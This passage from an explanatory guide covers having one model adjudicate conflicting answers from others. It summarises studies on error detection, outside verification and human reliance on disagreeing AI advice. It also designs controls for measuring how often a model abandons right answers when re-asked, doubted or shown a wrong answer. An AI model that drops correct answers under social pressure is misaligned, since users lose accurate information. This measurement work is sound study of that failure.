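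Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) report in *LLMs cannot spot math errors* that leading models of the time struggled to find the first wrong step in a pupil's solution, even when they had a correct solution to compare it with. They did better after first writing a corrected version of the pupil's own solution. Such a version stays close to the pupil's work, even when the correct solution they were given takes a different route from the start. This suggests that when two answers use different methods, the user can ask the adjudicator to correct A's solution with as few changes as possible, then check the first line it changed.

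Checking steps separately also seems to help. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) has a model work out which earlier steps each step depends on. It then checks each step's mathematics without the rest of the solution, and identifies which later steps rely on an error. In A's solution, "5% of £80 is £4" is correct arithmetic, but it relies on the mistake of adding the two percentages. In an example from the paper, this method found two errors that a model reading the whole solution had missed.

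Finding where two solutions differ should be easier than finding an error, because the adjudicator doesn't need to know which is right. But the first difference may be harmless, as when two correct solutions do the same sums in a different order, and the user then has to ask for the next difference. Comparing the solutions also won't reveal a mistake that both make before they diverge.

The final check should use something outside the models' text. A calculator can check arithmetic, and a program should be run rather than judged by a model's prediction of its output. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original. For facts, the user should open the source and check its date. The inputs need checking as well as the operation, as Full Fact's small-boats example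 showed.

### Controls for researchers

To compare how often a model concedes to right and wrong answers, researchers need both kinds of answer from the same source. If the right answers came from a strong model and the wrong ones from a weak model, a difference in how often the model concedes could be due to style. Researchers can avoid this by sampling one model repeatedly on each question and keeping one right and one wrong reply. This also avoids using arguments written on request to defend a wrong answer, which may be more forceful than ordinary mistakes.

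The other controls vary what B receives after its first answer:

| What B receives | What could make it change its answer |
|---|---|
| The same question again, with no challenge | Random variation |
| A request to check its answer | The above, and the hint of doubt |
| Its own answer, presented as another model's | The above, and the source label |
| Another model's wrong answer | The above, and a misleading answer or argument |
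| Another model's right answer | The above, and a correct answer or argument |

Suppose B abandons 8% of its right answers when it is simply asked the question again, 20% when it is asked to check its answer, and 30% when it is shown a wrong answer. Showing B a wrong answer instead of asking it to check then accounts for only 10 of the 30 points. Asking for a check can have a large effect, as it did for Shu's code reviewers.

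Researchers can test the label's effect by showing B its own answer under another model's name, which adds no new argument. If B then finds fault with the answer it just gave, the answer's content can't be the reason. They can also show B one of its less common answers to the same question, labelled once as its own and once as another model's. Both times B sees the same alternative to its original answer, and only the label changes.

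The wording of the baseline needs testing too. In Parikh's study, adding "right?" lowered agreement by 7 points compared with asking "Is Luna the better choice?" but by 17 points compared with asking "Should I go with Luna?". With both names in the question, the drop was about 1 point. Depending on the baseline, the same models could seem resistant to a leading question or almost indifferent to it. Using several baseline wordings guards against mistaking an effect of the baseline for a property of the model.

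How many questions does such an experiment need? Suppose a model concedes to 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones. The usual formula for the number of items in each group is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two rates and $\bar{p}$ is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.90 and 0.60, the formula gives

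$$n = \frac{(1.96 \times 0.612 + 0.84 \times 0.574)^2}{0.30^2} \approx 31.5$$

or 32 items in each group. Telling 90% from 80% would take about 199.

The items must be different questions, because asking 8 questions four times each does not give 32 independent results. Collecting natural disagreements takes many questions. In the 100-question example, A was right on 12 disagreements and wrong on 11, so collecting 32 of each kind would take about 290 questions.

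### What readers do with conflicting answers

Even in a well-run comparison, the reader may trust the wrong answer, but an early experiment suggests that seeing a conflict makes people read more carefully. Lee, Son and colleagues (2024), in *One vs. Many*, gave 252 people one, two or three passages generated with GPT-3.5 about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the correct answer, the United Kingdom, and others gave Germany. When the passages conflicted, participants thought less of the AI's ability but understood the information better. The effects were larger with two passages than with three. The experiment used only this question.

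In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured reliance more directly. They asked 348 people to predict strangers' incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether someone would want a second date. People gave an answer, saw advice and then gave a final answer. The advice came from simple statistical models, each right on 70% of the cases, with explanations written by GPT-4o. People with three advisers were about 3 to 4 percentage points more accurate than people with one on the income and dating tasks, with no clear difference on reoffending. People with five advisers were no more accurate than people with three.

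The results for three advisers show what disagreement did when a person's first answer differed from the majority's:

| Task | Switched to a right majority, unanimous | Switched to a right majority, 2–1 split | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, unanimous | Kept a right answer against a wrong majority, 2–1 split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
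| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

Seeing advisers disagree made people less likely to trust wrong advice, but also less likely to trust right advice. When people had first disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 47% to 51% of the time if the advisers were split and 53% to 57% if they were unanimous. With five advisers, a 3–2 split did not improve accuracy and lowered confidence on two of the three tasks. The splits arose naturally, so the unanimous and divided cases may also have differed in difficulty.

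Experienced quiz players reacted similarly when they saw answers from AI systems built on language models. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed 23 players in teams that answered a question, saw answers from two AI systems and then chose a final answer. Teams switched 82% of the time when both systems gave the same right answer, but only 45% when the systems disagreed, even if one of them was right. Teams rarely gave up a right answer for a wrong one (1.7%), but they did so more than 10% of the time when both systems agreed on the wrong answer.

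Teams also failed to adopt an available right answer 64.5% of the time when one system repeated their wrong answer. The systems' stated confidence helped little, since decisions that relied on it were right only 52.3% of the time. When the two systems disagreed, teams got better at picking the right one, improving from 27% to 75% over the rounds. Ordinary users rarely get feedback that quickly, and the systems used older models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

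The form of an answer also affects how much people rely on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people single answers with and without explanations and links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. A reader comparing two chatbots may therefore do better to look at their sources before their arguments.

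### Questions without an outside check

When no calculation or source can settle any step of a disagreement, agreement among models is a poor substitute. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and human readers picked out. Two models from 2024 agreed with each other 1.4 times as much as two readers did, and two models from 2026 agreed 4.4 times as much. Models' agreement with readers also rose, but it stopped at the level of agreement between two readers. On questions of taste or value, several models may therefore give the same answer even though people would be divided.

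The procedure can still separate facts from values. Suppose two models disagree about whether a town should close a street to cars. Their forecasts of what will happen to the shops may differ, and there may be evidence about that from other towns. They may also differ on how much weight to give quiet streets compared with easy access, which the user has to decide. If the question is about a dispute between two people, the user can ask it with both described in the third person, then ask it again as each person in turn, to check whether the verdict depends on who is asking.

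A forecast can be checked only after the outcome is known. The user can ask each model for a probability in several fresh sessions, record the average, and later calculate its Brier score. This is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If model A gives a probability of 70%, model B gives 40% and the event happens, A scores 0.09 and B scores 0.36. One event is weak evidence of which model forecasts better, so the user needs scores from many events.
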